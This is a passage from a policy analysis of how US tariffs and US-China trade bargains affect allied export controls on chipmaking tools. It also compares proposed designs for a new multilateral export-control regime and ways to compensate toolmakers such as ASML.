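2. Washington can raise or lower the tariff quickly enough to reward or punish a decision on export controls.
3. Washington is willing to use the tariff for this purpose, even if it has to give up something else it wants.

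Access to the American market seems to matter far more to the Japanese and South Korean governments than toolmakers' sales to China. The two countries promised a combined $900 billion of investment in return for lower tariffs and other benefits, whereas the five largest toolmakers together sold $38 billion to China in their 2024 financial years. The comparison is rough, because investments can earn a return and the sales recur every year.

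The forced-labour tariffs also show that a small threat can change foreign laws. In June 2026 the administration proposed a rate of 12.5 percent for Honduras, India and Sri Lanka. In July all three banned imports made with forced labour, and Washington lowered their rate to 10 percent. But India's ban covers no goods until the government names some, and when JETRO described the ban, officials had not yet set out how they would choose them. An ally under pressure could likewise add a tool to its export control list and then approve most of the licence applications.

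The second premise has weakened since the Supreme Court's ruling. Under the emergency law, Trump could change a country's tariff rate by signing an order. Section 301 requires an investigation and a finding that the country's practices are unfair. The investigation into excess capacity took eight months. To openly punish the Dutch government with Section 301 tariffs for licensing ASML's sales, American officials would have to argue that those sales are an unfair practice. They could still informally threaten to be less generous in other trade decisions.

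The third premise is the weakest. In the summer of 2025, when Washington had the most leverage, it asked for investment, energy purchases and access for American farmers and carmakers. Its deal with South Korea also covered nuclear-powered submarines. Washington may also have asked for stricter controls on chipmaking tools, but none of the published texts show that it got them.

Fear of Washington affects how allies behave. Digi24 reported that the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, asked EU trade ministers at their meeting on 30 November 2026 to handle the MATCH Act discreetly to avoid provoking the Americans. But discretion is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than refusing a Chinese order.

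### Do tariffs make allies less willing to cooperate?

The opposing argument is that tariffs make allies less willing to join export controls. An ally that joins loses sales immediately, but has to trust Washington to keep tariffs low and maintain US controls for years afterwards. On this view, Washington's record on tariffs makes allies doubt such promises, and their voters resent giving up sales for a partner that taxes their exports.

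Washington has a mixed record of keeping its tariff promises to allies. It has so far respected the 15 percent limit. After losing in court, it charged the EU, Japan and South Korea less than that, and in November 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said of the negotiated limits, "We're sticking to that." Washington has been less reliable on smaller promises. JETRO notes that it never introduced the tariff exemptions it had offered Japan and South Korea for natural resources that the United States lacks.

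Europeans also complain that Washington has not fully delivered lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. The August 2025 statement gives little support for that complaint, because the two sides said only that they "intend to consider the possibility" of cooperating on those metals.

US tariffs give allies reason to doubt that Washington rewards concessions, possibly including new export controls. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and now faces a 12.5 percent tariff, the same headline rate as dozens of countries, including China. (China's total rate is higher because of earlier tariffs, and Japan's rate includes the normal duty.) At least 12 trading partners that had adopted or were preparing forced-labour rules also stayed at 12.5 percent, and American officials did not explain in detail why those rules fell short.

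The effect of resentment over tariffs is harder to measure. CSIS argues that domestic politics in the Netherlands and Japan do not favour closer cooperation with Washington. It mainly blames Trump's comments about Japan and his recurring threats to invade a NATO ally, and mentions tariffs as a further strain. In answers to parliament, the Dutch government objected to American jurisdiction over Dutch companies and to broad refusals of licences, but it would probably have made both objections without the tariffs.

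CSIS also expects allies to fear that they could face new tariffs or lose access to American weapons and intelligence if they defy American controls. That fear would give Washington leverage for now, but it would also give allies a reason to depend less on the United States.

### Washington's bargains with Beijing

An ally also has to consider whether the United States will keep the controls it asks others to copy. In 2025 and 2026, it relaxed several of its own export controls in return for concessions or money.

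| American control | Imposed | Relaxed | What Washington received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for chip-design software | May 2025 | July 2025 | China resumed licensing rare-earth magnets |
| Licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025 | August 2025 | 15% of the proceeds |
| Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | November 2025 | China suspended limits on rare earths |
| Presumption of denial for chips such as Nvidia's H200 | 2022 | January 2026 | A quarter of the proceeds |

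The details of the first two cases come from Rogowsky (2026), in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*.

#### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule, which briefly covered Nexperia, was meant to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. It applies to foreign companies that are at least 50 percent owned by listed firms, directly or indirectly, and officials add the stakes together. If one listed chipmaker owned 30 percent of a new factory and another owned 20 percent, the factory would face restrictions too. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) notes that only ownership counts, so a listed company could control a factory through its board and avoid the rule by holding a smaller stake.

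The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and Washington suspended the rule from 10 November in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions. In September 2026, the two governments extended the truce until 10 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The Commerce Department then extended the rule's suspension to the same date. The department gave no substantive reason of its own and put off considering public comments on the rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

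If Japan had copied the rule in October 2025, Tokyo Electron would have had to turn away subsidiaries that its American competitors could soon supply again without the extra restrictions. Japan would also have risked Chinese retaliation, while the United States used its own rule to get rare earths.

#### The H200 sales

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an AI chip one generation behind its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. In January, shortly before Trump signed the 25 percent chip tariff, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would deny export licenses for some chips and began reviewing applications case by case, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes 25% Targeted Chip Tariffs, Citing National Security Concerns* (2026).

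The US government appears to be using the tariff to collect its share of Nvidia's chip sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax chips that arrive from Taiwan before Nvidia sends them on to China. The H200 falls within the tariff's technical limits, as described in Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026), and the exemptions cover most chips that stay in the United States.

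Nvidia has since stopped these sales, according to Eastland. Congress also plans to bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Commerce Department tightened other chip rules in November 2026, so the US has tightened some controls while loosening others. The difficulty for allies is that the rules change often, partly for reasons unrelated to security. In *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the law firm Dechert describes export controls as "closely intertwined" with American trade policy.

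Washington has kept its countrywide controls on advanced chipmaking tools throughout the truce, so these bargains do not prove that it would trade away its tool controls. It came closest to doing so with the Affiliates Rule, which would have stopped some sales of less advanced tools to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

### An illustration: how doubts raise the price

The earlier model of two countries with rival etching tools can show how these doubts interact. In that model, with invented numbers, an ally gets 10 if both countries sell to China, 15 if both stop, 18 if it alone sells and 0 if it alone stops. Suppose that the other country is the United States and that:

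- *p* is the chance that the United States keeps its own control;
- *t* is what an American tariff would cost the ally if it refused to stop selling; and
- *q* is the chance that the ally faces the same tariff even if it stops.

If the ally stops, it can expect 15*p* − *qt*. If it keeps selling, it can expect 18*p* + 10(1 − *p*) − *t*. It therefore does better by stopping only if

*t*(1 − *q*) > 10 − 7*p*

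| What the ally believes | The tariff must cost it more than |
|---|---|
| Washington will certainly keep its control and its promise on tariffs | 3 |
| Washington has an 80% chance of keeping its control | 4.4 |
| The same, and a 50% chance of facing the tariff anyway | 8.8 |
| The same, and giving in costs the government 2 in domestic support | 12.8 |

In this example, allies' doubts and resentment more than quadruple the tariff threat Washington needs to get their cooperation. Tariffs can therefore give Washington leverage and still be a poor way to win cooperation, if using them makes allies trust Washington less. Washington could also improve its chances without a new threat by making its own controls and tariff promises more reliable.

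The model fits Japan better than the Netherlands. No American company sells immersion lithography machines, so ASML would not lose orders to an American rival if Washington relaxed its controls. The Dutch government would still care whether Washington kept its promises on tariffs.

### Allied controls before and after April 2025

If the tariffs had a large effect, the pace or content of allied controls might have changed after April 2025. The table lists the main steps on chipmaking tools.

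| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | Controls on 23 types of tool |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Controls on the more precise immersion machines and some deposition tools |
| September 2024 | Netherlands and Japan | Controls on the NXT:1980i class; controls on certain electron microscopes |
| January 2025 | Netherlands and Japan | Further Dutch controls announced, in force from 1 April; Japanese plan for 21 more items |
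| *April 2025* | *United States* | *Tariffs on almost all trading partners* |
| September 2025 | EU | Common controls on immersion, deposition and etching tools, in force from November |
| December 2025 | Britain | Similar controls |
| November 2026 | EU | A second group of common controls |

Allied governments kept adding export controls after Trump announced his tariffs. EU member states accepted the commitments behind their first common list on 23 May 2025, seven weeks after the announcement. That list is weak evidence of the tariffs' effect, because the European Commission had proposed the method in January 2024 and several countries had already adopted national lists. The second group of commitments is better evidence because member states accepted it in April 2026, after a year of tariffs. Resentment over the tariffs therefore did not prevent cooperation that also suited the EU.

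The record also does not support the argument that tariffs give Washington leverage over its allies. Washington mainly wants them to refuse more customers and restrict servicing. No ally has publicly adopted a presumption of denial for China since the tariffs began, but none had done so before, so the tariffs may have made no difference.

The country that seems to have slowed down is Japan, which appears to have added nothing on the scale of its January 2025 plan. There are several possible explanations besides tariffs:

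- **Washington stopped leading.** The Commerce Department has made no major update to its controls on chipmaking tools since December 2024, and it has fewer experienced officials left to negotiate with allies.
- **Washington wanted calm with Beijing.** New allied controls could have upset the truce.
- **Beijing became more threatening.** It restricted rare earths in 2025, held up Nexperia's chips and then imposed trade measures on Japan.
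- **The easier controls were already in place.** Most of the remaining disputes concern older tools, particular customers and servicing, which cost toolmakers more.

American inaction is probably the main reason the Dutch and Japanese governments have not expanded their controls further. They agreed to their first controls within four months of the American rules of October 2022, and they announced more within two months of the American update of December 2024. Since then, the United States has not taken a comparable step on tools for them to follow.

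The available evidence does not settle whether US tariffs affect allied cooperation on export controls. The EU, Japan and South Korea all negotiated the same 15 percent rate, so comparing them cannot show the effect of a higher or lower tariff. The US truce with Beijing also began in the same year as the tariffs, which makes their effects hard to separate. Better evidence would be a case where Washington offered an ally a lower tariff in return for a specific export control, or where an ally gave tariffs as its reason for refusing a US request for one, but no such case is public.

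### Who can make a promise for Washington?

An ally that tightened its controls in December would not know what American companies could sell in February, because several American policies could change within weeks. Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. If they do not extend the truce, it ends on 10 January and the Affiliates Rule comes back into force. Washington's proposed excess-capacity tariff on China would then be 40 percent instead of 20. On 9 November, China extended by two months its own suspension of restrictions on two groups of American organisations, according to Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026).

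The MATCH Act is a further difficulty. When European officials complained about the bill, the White House replied that Congress had come up with it and that the administration had not wanted it and could do little about it, according to a senior European official quoted by Digi24. European governments had hoped for months that Trump's more pragmatic approach to chip exports would stop the bill. Pete Ricketts, its lead sponsor in the Senate, told Politico he would not amend it to protect European industry.

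The White House's answer is only partly convincing. A president can threaten a veto, and a year earlier the White House helped get another chip bill removed from the defence package. It may have decided that the MATCH Act was not worth a similar fight. The allies have reason to be discouraged whether the administration could not stop Congress or chose not to try.

The administration can still promise to interpret the law generously, approve servicing licences or keep tariffs at 15 percent. But a later president could reverse any of these decisions, Congress could override them, and the courts have already struck down one set of tariffs. The 2025 trade deals offer little protection because they are joint statements and presidential orders that Congress never enacted.

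The MATCH Act would prevent a president from trading away its minimum controls on tools, but it contains no comparable commitment on tariffs. An ally that wants lower tariffs in return for stricter controls would be safer if Congress wrote the tariff cuts into law, or if the cuts took effect before the ally gave up its sales.

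## What form could a new regime take?

Most proposals for a new regime come from Washington think tanks and former American officials. They deal at length with who should belong and why the Wassenaar Arrangement no longer works, but much more briefly with the points on which the United States, the Netherlands and Japan differ: which customers to refuse, whether to maintain machines already in China, and what to do about a member that sells anyway. The main options are a Wassenaar Arrangement that works around Russia, a small regime of toolmaking countries, a broader regime of democracies, and the existing informal understanding. Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain coalition that the Netherlands joined in June 2026, has most of the right members but no export-control rules.

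### Wassenaar without Russia

Wassenaar's members cannot expel Russia without its consent, but the other 41 could agree on new control-list entries without it and write them into national law. American and EU officials discussed both expelling Russia and carrying on without it in January 2024, according to a CSIS analysis by Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch. The EU has since adopted a version of the second approach for its 27 countries.

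Keeping the Wassenaar Arrangement but excluding Russia would preserve an existing secretariat and a control list that many national laws already rely on. In CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*, Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, acknowledges the advantage of having a secretariat already in place, but he expects other members to oppose Russia's exclusion. He thinks the result would be "Wassenaar minus three or four". The remaining members would still include countries such as India and Turkey, which have little reason to antagonise China over machines they do not make.

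A longer list would also leave the main dispute unresolved, because each government would still decide for itself whether to license a sale to China.

### A small regime of toolmaking countries

Reinsch prefers a series of "mini-regimes", each covering one technology and open only to the countries that make it. Smaller groups would find it easier to agree. If each government had a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposed control, independently of the others, all members would accept it 73 percent of the time in a group of three, 53 percent in a group of six, and only about 1 percent in a group of 41. Real governments influence one another, so the difference would be smaller.

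Reinsch considers the 2023 understanding on chipmaking tools to be essentially a mini-regime already. He does not explain how members would judge licence applications or respond to a violation.

In CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, James Lewis, who helped negotiate Wassenaar, recommends a political agreement with a common control list. He thinks no country would sign a binding treaty or give Washington the kind of veto it had in CoCom. He would let allies chair the working groups and offer them something outside export controls, such as intelligence cooperation. He warns that the allies do not share Washington's concern with preserving American technological dominance, and would instead build the case for a regime on China's theft of intellectual property and its coercion of other countries.

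The 2026 Just Security article *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes a six-member "CoCom 2.0" made up of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. They would start by controlling chipmaking tools and later extend the controls to the rest of the chip supply chain. Germany and South Korea would bring in important suppliers of parts and tools. Taiwan would be harder to include because none of the other five recognises it as a state and Beijing would probably treat its membership as a provocation.

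The article bases its plan on the STRIDE Act, a bill that would require the State Department to seek common controls with allies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026. The text introduced in November 2025, U.S. Congress' *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act* (2025), lists goals that include limits on servicing, joint monitoring to prevent backfilling, and shared information about buyers. It does not create a joint body or give allies a vote.

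The STRIDE Act, as introduced, contained a threat as well as an incentive, though Just Security presents it as the incentive and the MATCH Act as the threat. If the State Department judged that a country's measures did not "fully prevent" the transfer of chip technology, it would ask for a plan of action within 21 days. It would also recommend ways to apply the foreign direct product rule to that country's goods and would name companies there for the Entity List. Hardly any country could fully prevent such transfers, so American officials would have had wide discretion over whom to penalise.

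### A broader regime of democracies

Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, and Emily Weinstein, then a researcher at CSET, propose a fifth export-control regime alongside Wassenaar and the three that cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology (Wolf and Weinstein 2022). It would adopt controls that Russia blocks elsewhere. It would also address human rights abuses, fragile supply chains, the military use of civilian technology, and Chinese economic dominance where this could threaten security.

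Members would have to give their agencies the legal power to control exports to particular countries, companies and uses. They would also align their licensing policies and spend more on enforcement. In return, they would remove most export controls on trade with one another, and the United States would exempt their exports from most of its extraterritorial rules.

Wolf and Weinstein expect that trying to do all this at once would fail. They suggest starting with a common control on unlisted goods for military users in countries under an arms embargo. That would be a useful test for the Netherlands, which does not treat the EU's 1989 arms embargo on China as grounds for even requiring exporters to report such sales.

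A year later, Wolf's *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* added ten standards for national agencies. Under these standards, governments should be able to restrict what their citizens do as well as what their companies ship, which would let them control servicing. Licensing officials should coordinate their policies and share declassified versions of secret information. Members should not use controls for purely protectionist purposes.

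That last condition is hard to apply to a regime also meant to counter economic dominance. Wolf and Weinstein leave open when such a control becomes trade protection. The question matters legally in the Netherlands, which had to justify its 2023 controls on grounds of public security and left economic leadership out of the published order.

In *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, Benson and Mouradian go further and propose combining export controls with investment screening and coordinated industrial strategy. This would let governments negotiate controls and compensation together, but it would also involve more ministries, which would probably slow the talks.

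### Keeping the understanding informal

The three governments could also keep their current arrangement. Liza Tobin, a former US National Security Council official, proposed something similar in Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can't Adapt to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says* (2022). She wanted Washington to abandon the standing-regime model and work with small groups of countries, one technology at a time. More recently, CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* called for a flexible system in which different groups of partners could act quickly.

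An informal arrangement worked in 2023, when Washington was pressing for action, and it spared the Dutch and Japanese governments from signing a document that named China. Wolf and Weinstein predicted that such arrangements would fade unless governments built them into their laws and routines. The lull since Washington's last major update of its tool controls, in December 2024, fits that prediction.

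The governments could strengthen the understanding without creating an institution. One model is the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. When one member has refused a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving an essentially identical one. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* suggests that governments also notify each other of exports in advance. Either step would let each of the three governments see what its partners were about to approve, which none can routinely do today.

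### Does Pax Silica contain an export-control duty?

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025, when Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain signed a declaration with the United States, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). On 24 June 2026, the Netherlands announced that it was joining. A day later, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reported that the Commission had signed for the EU. Germany joined at about the same time.

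The *Pax Silica Declaration* expresses a wish to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and software. It does not contain the words "export" or "China". The closest it comes to a control is recognising the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies". This wording leaves each government with the rules it already has, so a member could license every immersion machine that China ordered without breaking the declaration.

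IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) lists coordinated export controls among the members' methods. The members may discuss controls, but the Pax Silica declaration does not require them to. It has no control list, voting rule, penalties or procedure for sharing information about refused licences. *Pax Silica*, by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes the declaration as a non-binding statement that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

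CEPA's *Pax Silica* criticised the coalition for vague commitments and for not including Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany as full members. The Netherlands and Germany have since signed, but the coalition has also become more varied. In June its American organiser, Jacob Helberg, expected Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama to join within the week. These countries may help with minerals or investment, but they would add nothing to talks about lithography.

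In the same week, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI, as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported. The declaration favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), so it does not fill the gap either.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, used a trip to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act. Pax Silica gives the toolmaking countries a place to meet. A smaller group could negotiate controls there, but it would have to write the rules from scratch.

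### The designs compared

The table shows what each design would require. "Open" means that its supporters have not specified an answer.

| | Wassenaar without Russia | Toolmaking countries | Wolf and Weinstein's regime | Informal understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The other 41 | Three to six | A core group of technologically advanced democracies, not named | United States, Netherlands, Japan |
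| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus in Reinsch's version | Open | Each government decides |
| Scope | Arms and dual-use goods | Chipmaking tools, perhaps later parts and materials | Goods, software, technology, buyers and uses | Tools on three national lists |
| Licensing policy | National | Open (Reinsch) or harmonised (Just Security) | Harmonised | National |
| Servicing | Only through listed parts, software and technology | Open, but a goal of the STRIDE Act | Possible through controls on citizens' activities | Three different rules |
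| Refused licences | Members report some refusals | Open | Officials coordinate and share information | No known procedure |
| A member sells anyway | No penalty | Open (Reinsch) or American controls (Just Security) | Open | No agreed penalty |

Wolf and Weinstein offer members an exemption from American extraterritorial rules as a reason to join. They do not discuss taking it away, but Washington could do so in response to a violation. The other members would have no equivalent response if the United States broke the rules. Just Security's version has the same imbalance, because American officials would judge the allies without being judged themselves.

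### One application under each design

Suppose a Chinese-owned factory uses 95 percent of its wafers for 28-nanometre chips and the rest for 14-nanometre chips. It applies to buy one of ASML's NXT:1980i immersion machines with a five-year service contract.

The 41 Wassenaar members other than Russia might begin a new regime by copying the EU's entry for lithography. That entry leaves out ASML's NXT:1980i, so selling the machine to China would still depend on the Dutch national list. Even if the members agreed on a wider entry, the Dutch government would still decide by itself whether to license the sale. If it refused, Japan could still allow Nikon to export a similar machine. The list would not cover a service engineer's visit unless the engineer supplied controlled parts, software or technology.

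**A regime of toolmaking countries.** The members could agree only on a list of controlled tools, or also on a licensing policy. Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell a listed tool to a Chinese factory that mainly makes older chips but also makes some at 14 nanometres. If the members shared only a list, the Dutch government could approve the sale. If they also shared a licensing policy, they would have to decide how much advanced production makes a factory advanced. The American rules would treat this factory as advanced because 14 nanometres is below their threshold of 16, and officials would apply a presumption of denial. A rule based on what the factory mainly makes would allow the sale.

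The members could also approve the sale with conditions. The factory might have to keep the machine on its 28-nanometre line and accept inspections, and would lose its service contract if it broke the agreement. ASML's engineers regularly visit customers' factories, so they could confirm that the machine was still there. But they might not be able to tell which chips it was printing, and ASML would not want customers to see its engineers as inspectors.

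Under Wolf and Weinstein's regime, officials would look mainly at the buyer. If the members had the factory on a common list, all of them would deny it the machine, unlisted parts and help from their own citizens. This is the only design that would clearly cover the whole service contract. If the factory was not on the list, the members would apply their common policy for the machine. The Netherlands would probably need new legislation to take part on these terms.

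Under an informal understanding, the Dutch government would decide case by case whether to allow exports, and might never publish its decisions. American officials could try to persuade it to refuse. If the MATCH Act passed, they could also threaten to apply US rules unless Dutch controls had the same practical effect.

**Pax Silica.** Membership would not change the outcome.

China probably already has more suitable immersion machines than Huawei needs, so a regime that refused all such sales would mostly slow the growth of Chinese memory and 28-nanometre production. The members' disagreement over whether they want that is more basic than the question of which institution should decide. Just Security favours slowing this growth and describes China's growing share of ordinary chips as a means of economic coercion, whereas the Dutch government wants to prevent particular uses.

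### How could members share the losses?

No costed plan for compensating toolmakers appears to exist. Reinsch, Lewis, Wolf and Weinstein, and Just Security all discuss cooperation, but none gives a figure for what a member would lose or should get in return. One common objection Wolf lists is that a new regime would offer countries only more controls and more economic harm.

J.P. Morgan's estimate that ASML would lose 10 percent of its revenue in 2028 gives a rough idea of the sum. If revenue stayed at the roughly €45 billion ASML expects for 2026, the loss would be €4.5 billion a year. At a gross margin of 52 percent, ASML would lose about €2.3 billion of gross profit. The United States' Pax Silica Fund, at $250 million, is about a tenth of that amount and is meant for infrastructure and critical minerals.

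#### Purchase commitments and new factories

Allied governments could promise orders to replace those from China. Replacing €4.5 billion in sales would take nearly 30 standard EUV machines a year, compared with the 48 EUV machines of all types that ASML shipped in 2025. Governments do not use these machines, so they would have to act through chipmakers, for example by subsidising factories.

Such a promise would be worth little in 2026, when ASML already has more demand than it can meet. It would be worth much more in a slump, so it could work like insurance. In a hypothetical agreement, the partners would bring forward factory projects whenever ASML's annual sales outside China fell below €30 billion, and cover half the shortfall with new orders. If sales fell to €26 billion, the partners would have to generate €2 billion in orders. The agreement would cost them nothing while sales stayed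 above the threshold. But chipmakers might delay orders in a weak year to qualify for a subsidy.

Subsidies for factories that make ordinary chips would match the lost sales better than extra EUV orders would, because these factories buy the same older tools as Chinese factories. The subsidies would also reduce dependence on Chinese chips, which Just Security lists among the benefits of a regime. But the factories take years to build and might need permanent support to compete with Chinese prices.

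#### Tariff relief

Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States is the closest existing example. According to Just Security, it gives Taiwan better access to the American market, and Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to add the foreign direct product rule to its own export controls. The EU, Japanese and South Korean deals of 2025 contain no such specific requirement.

The Taiwanese bargain may be hard to repeat with the Netherlands. Taiwan mainly buys advanced chipmaking tools, so stricter controls on them cost it less than they would cost the Netherlands. The United States also negotiates tariffs with the EU as a whole, so exporters in 27 countries would share the benefit of lower tariffs while ASML bore most of the loss. The Dutch government might accept that exchange, but the deal would not compensate ASML.

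#### Research funding and easier trade

Research grants would address the argument that sales to China fund the next generation of machines. ASML spends about €4.8 billion a year on research, so a joint programme could be useful without replacing all of ASML's lost profit. It might be easier to defend politically than a payment to shareholders, especially if toolmakers from every member country could apply. American companies would have a good case for inclusion because they have faced stricter controls since 2022.

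Washington could also speed up licensing for trade among members, as Wolf and Weinstein suggest. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 56 percent said American licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, and 54 percent said they had lost business because of delays. Faster reviews would cost far less than subsidies, but only part of the benefit would go to the companies that gave up sales in China.

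#### A narrower list

The simplest way to limit the losses is to restrict fewer tools. Members could control immersion machines, advanced etching and deposition tools, and servicing at advanced factories. In return, they could promise not to restrict dry lithography and other older tools. ASML would keep a substantial business in China, which took about 157 of its dry machines in 2024. China's own toolmakers would also still face competition in that market.

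A narrow list would suit governments that mainly fear advanced weapons and AI chips, but not those that also want to limit China's share of ordinary chips. Keeping the list narrow would also require restraint from Washington, because the House committee's version of the MATCH Act would let officials add older tools later.

### Legitimacy, new suppliers and national laws

#### A club of rich countries

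Wolf expects Beijing to tell other countries that a small group is hoarding technology at their expense. He calls the claim false but also quotes Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, who argued in 2022 that in certain technologies "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Critics can cite this as evidence that Washington wants to preserve an advantage as well as prevent military use.

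Taiwan, Singapore and Israel already follow the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists without belonging to it, so countries will sometimes adopt rules they did not write. They may be less willing to do so if the rules seem designed to protect the members' companies. A new regime could weaken that accusation by publishing its technical list and leaving sales to most countries unrestricted.

#### Suppliers outside the group

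Small groups also risk leaving out a country that later makes the same tools. When China began Project 909, a national chip programme, in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold it equipment while American officials were still discussing applications from American exporters, according to CSIS. Wolf adds that extraterritorial rules become less effective as foreign companies replace American parts and technology.

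A regime could invite any country whose companies begin to make a controlled tool. CSIS would also include Singapore, Israel and Taiwan for their role in the wider chip industry. Each new member would close a possible gap but make consensus harder, so a core group could write the list of controlled tools while the others only agreed to apply it.

This does not help with Chinese suppliers. Once Chinese companies can make enough of a good enough version of a tool, members that still restrict it give up sales for little benefit. Members could review the list regularly and remove such tools, as CoCom removed items in 1954. The minimum list in the House committee's version of the MATCH Act has no such procedure.

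#### Laws that do not name China

In 2022 Wolf and Weinstein thought most allies lacked the power to impose controls on specific countries outside the existing regimes. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 avoided this problem by using country-neutral wording. *The power of control*, from the European think tank ECFR, adds that the EU lacks a firm policy on China to guide such controls.

Members of a regime could use the same method, requiring a licence for every destination and then giving one another general permission to trade. For China, they could agree confidentially on the factors that should lead to a refusal. The Dutch government has withheld permission to export EUV machines there since 2019, so case-by-case review can produce a consistent result. Even with this guidance, a government could not refuse applications automatically, and a company could challenge a decision that ignored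 the facts of its application.

A common list of Chinese companies would be harder to adopt, because EU countries would have to rely on sanctions that all 27 of them approved. If the regime admitted only countries with the legal power to restrict exports to particular companies, as Wolf and Weinstein propose, it might have to start without the Netherlands, the only country that makes EUV machines. The founders could instead start with a common list of tools and a duty to consult each other before licensing them, and add controls on particular companies once the members had changed their laws.
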